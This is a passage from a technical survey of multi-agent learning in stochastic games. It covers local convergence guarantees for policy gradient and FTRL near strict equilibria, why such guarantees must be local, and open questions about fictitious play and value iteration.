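for every other policy profile π close to it, so the gradients pull play back towards π*. It is second-order stationary if the left-hand side is at most −μ‖π − π*‖² for some μ > 0.

Every strict equilibrium is second-order stationary, and every second-order stationary equilibrium is stable. Under Giannou and colleagues' assumption that play visits every state under every policy, the three classes coincide, so the guarantees cover only strict equilibria. If a player has two equally good actions in some state at π*, any mixture of them is also a best reply, so the player's payoff stays constant when only this mixture changes. The expression above is then zero, so π* is not stable. This rules out a second-order stationary equilibrium that is not strict, which Giannou and colleagues describe as not trivial to find.

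Policy gradient converges to such an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, if the players start close enough to it and take small enough steps. If players see only their own payoffs, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium falls like 1/√n after n games, as long as play stays nearby. The distance then falls like n^(−1/4), so coming within 0.1 takes about 10,000 games, ignoring constants.

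The rule converges much faster if players apply FTRL with the squared-length penalty to their policy gradients. Near a strict equilibrium, the scores of actions outside the equilibrium fall so far behind that their probabilities reach exactly zero after finitely many games, and play stays at the equilibrium.

The guarantee has to be local because other equilibria or cycles can also attract play, and noise can push play towards them. Giannou and colleagues conclude that play can converge with probability one from anywhere only if the equilibria's basins of attraction fill the policy space, except for a set of volume zero. They give potential games and two-player zero-sum games as examples. The version of Shapley's game has no strict equilibrium, so the local guarantee does not apply anywhere in its policy space.

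### Questions without a proof or a counterexample

The papers leave several cases open.

- *Does fictitious play combined with value iteration converge if payoffs are opposed in some states and identical in others?* Sayin lists this question as open, together with the case of different discount factors. The construction from Shapley's game shows that the answer to both is no if all players can affect the next state. If one player controls each state and beliefs do not depend on the number of rounds left, the question is still open.
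- *Which other stochastic games have the fictitious play property, meaning that beliefs always converge to an equilibrium?* Sayin and colleagues ask this with the results for finite games in mind, which include games where one player has two actions. The stage games would cause little trouble in that case, because a two-by-n game is still two-by-n whatever the players expect from the future. A proof would still have to show that the estimates of future value settle.
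- *Can players with fictitious-play rules learn without knowing the transition probabilities?* In 2022 Sayin and colleagues called this largely open outside zero-sum games. Donmez and colleagues have since given a related rule for identical interests, but their proof does not cover games that mix the two.
- *Must players agree on when epochs begin?* Sayin proposes letting them choose different epoch lengths, but proves nothing about this case.
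- *How do the speeds of one-timescale and two-timescale fictitious play compare?* Sayin and colleagues raise this question, and their own theorem gives no rate.
- *Do rules such as multiplicative weights have better local guarantees than policy gradient with projections?* Giannou and colleagues leave this open for general stochastic games. They also leave open what happens when players represent their policies by a limited number of parameters, as neural networks do.
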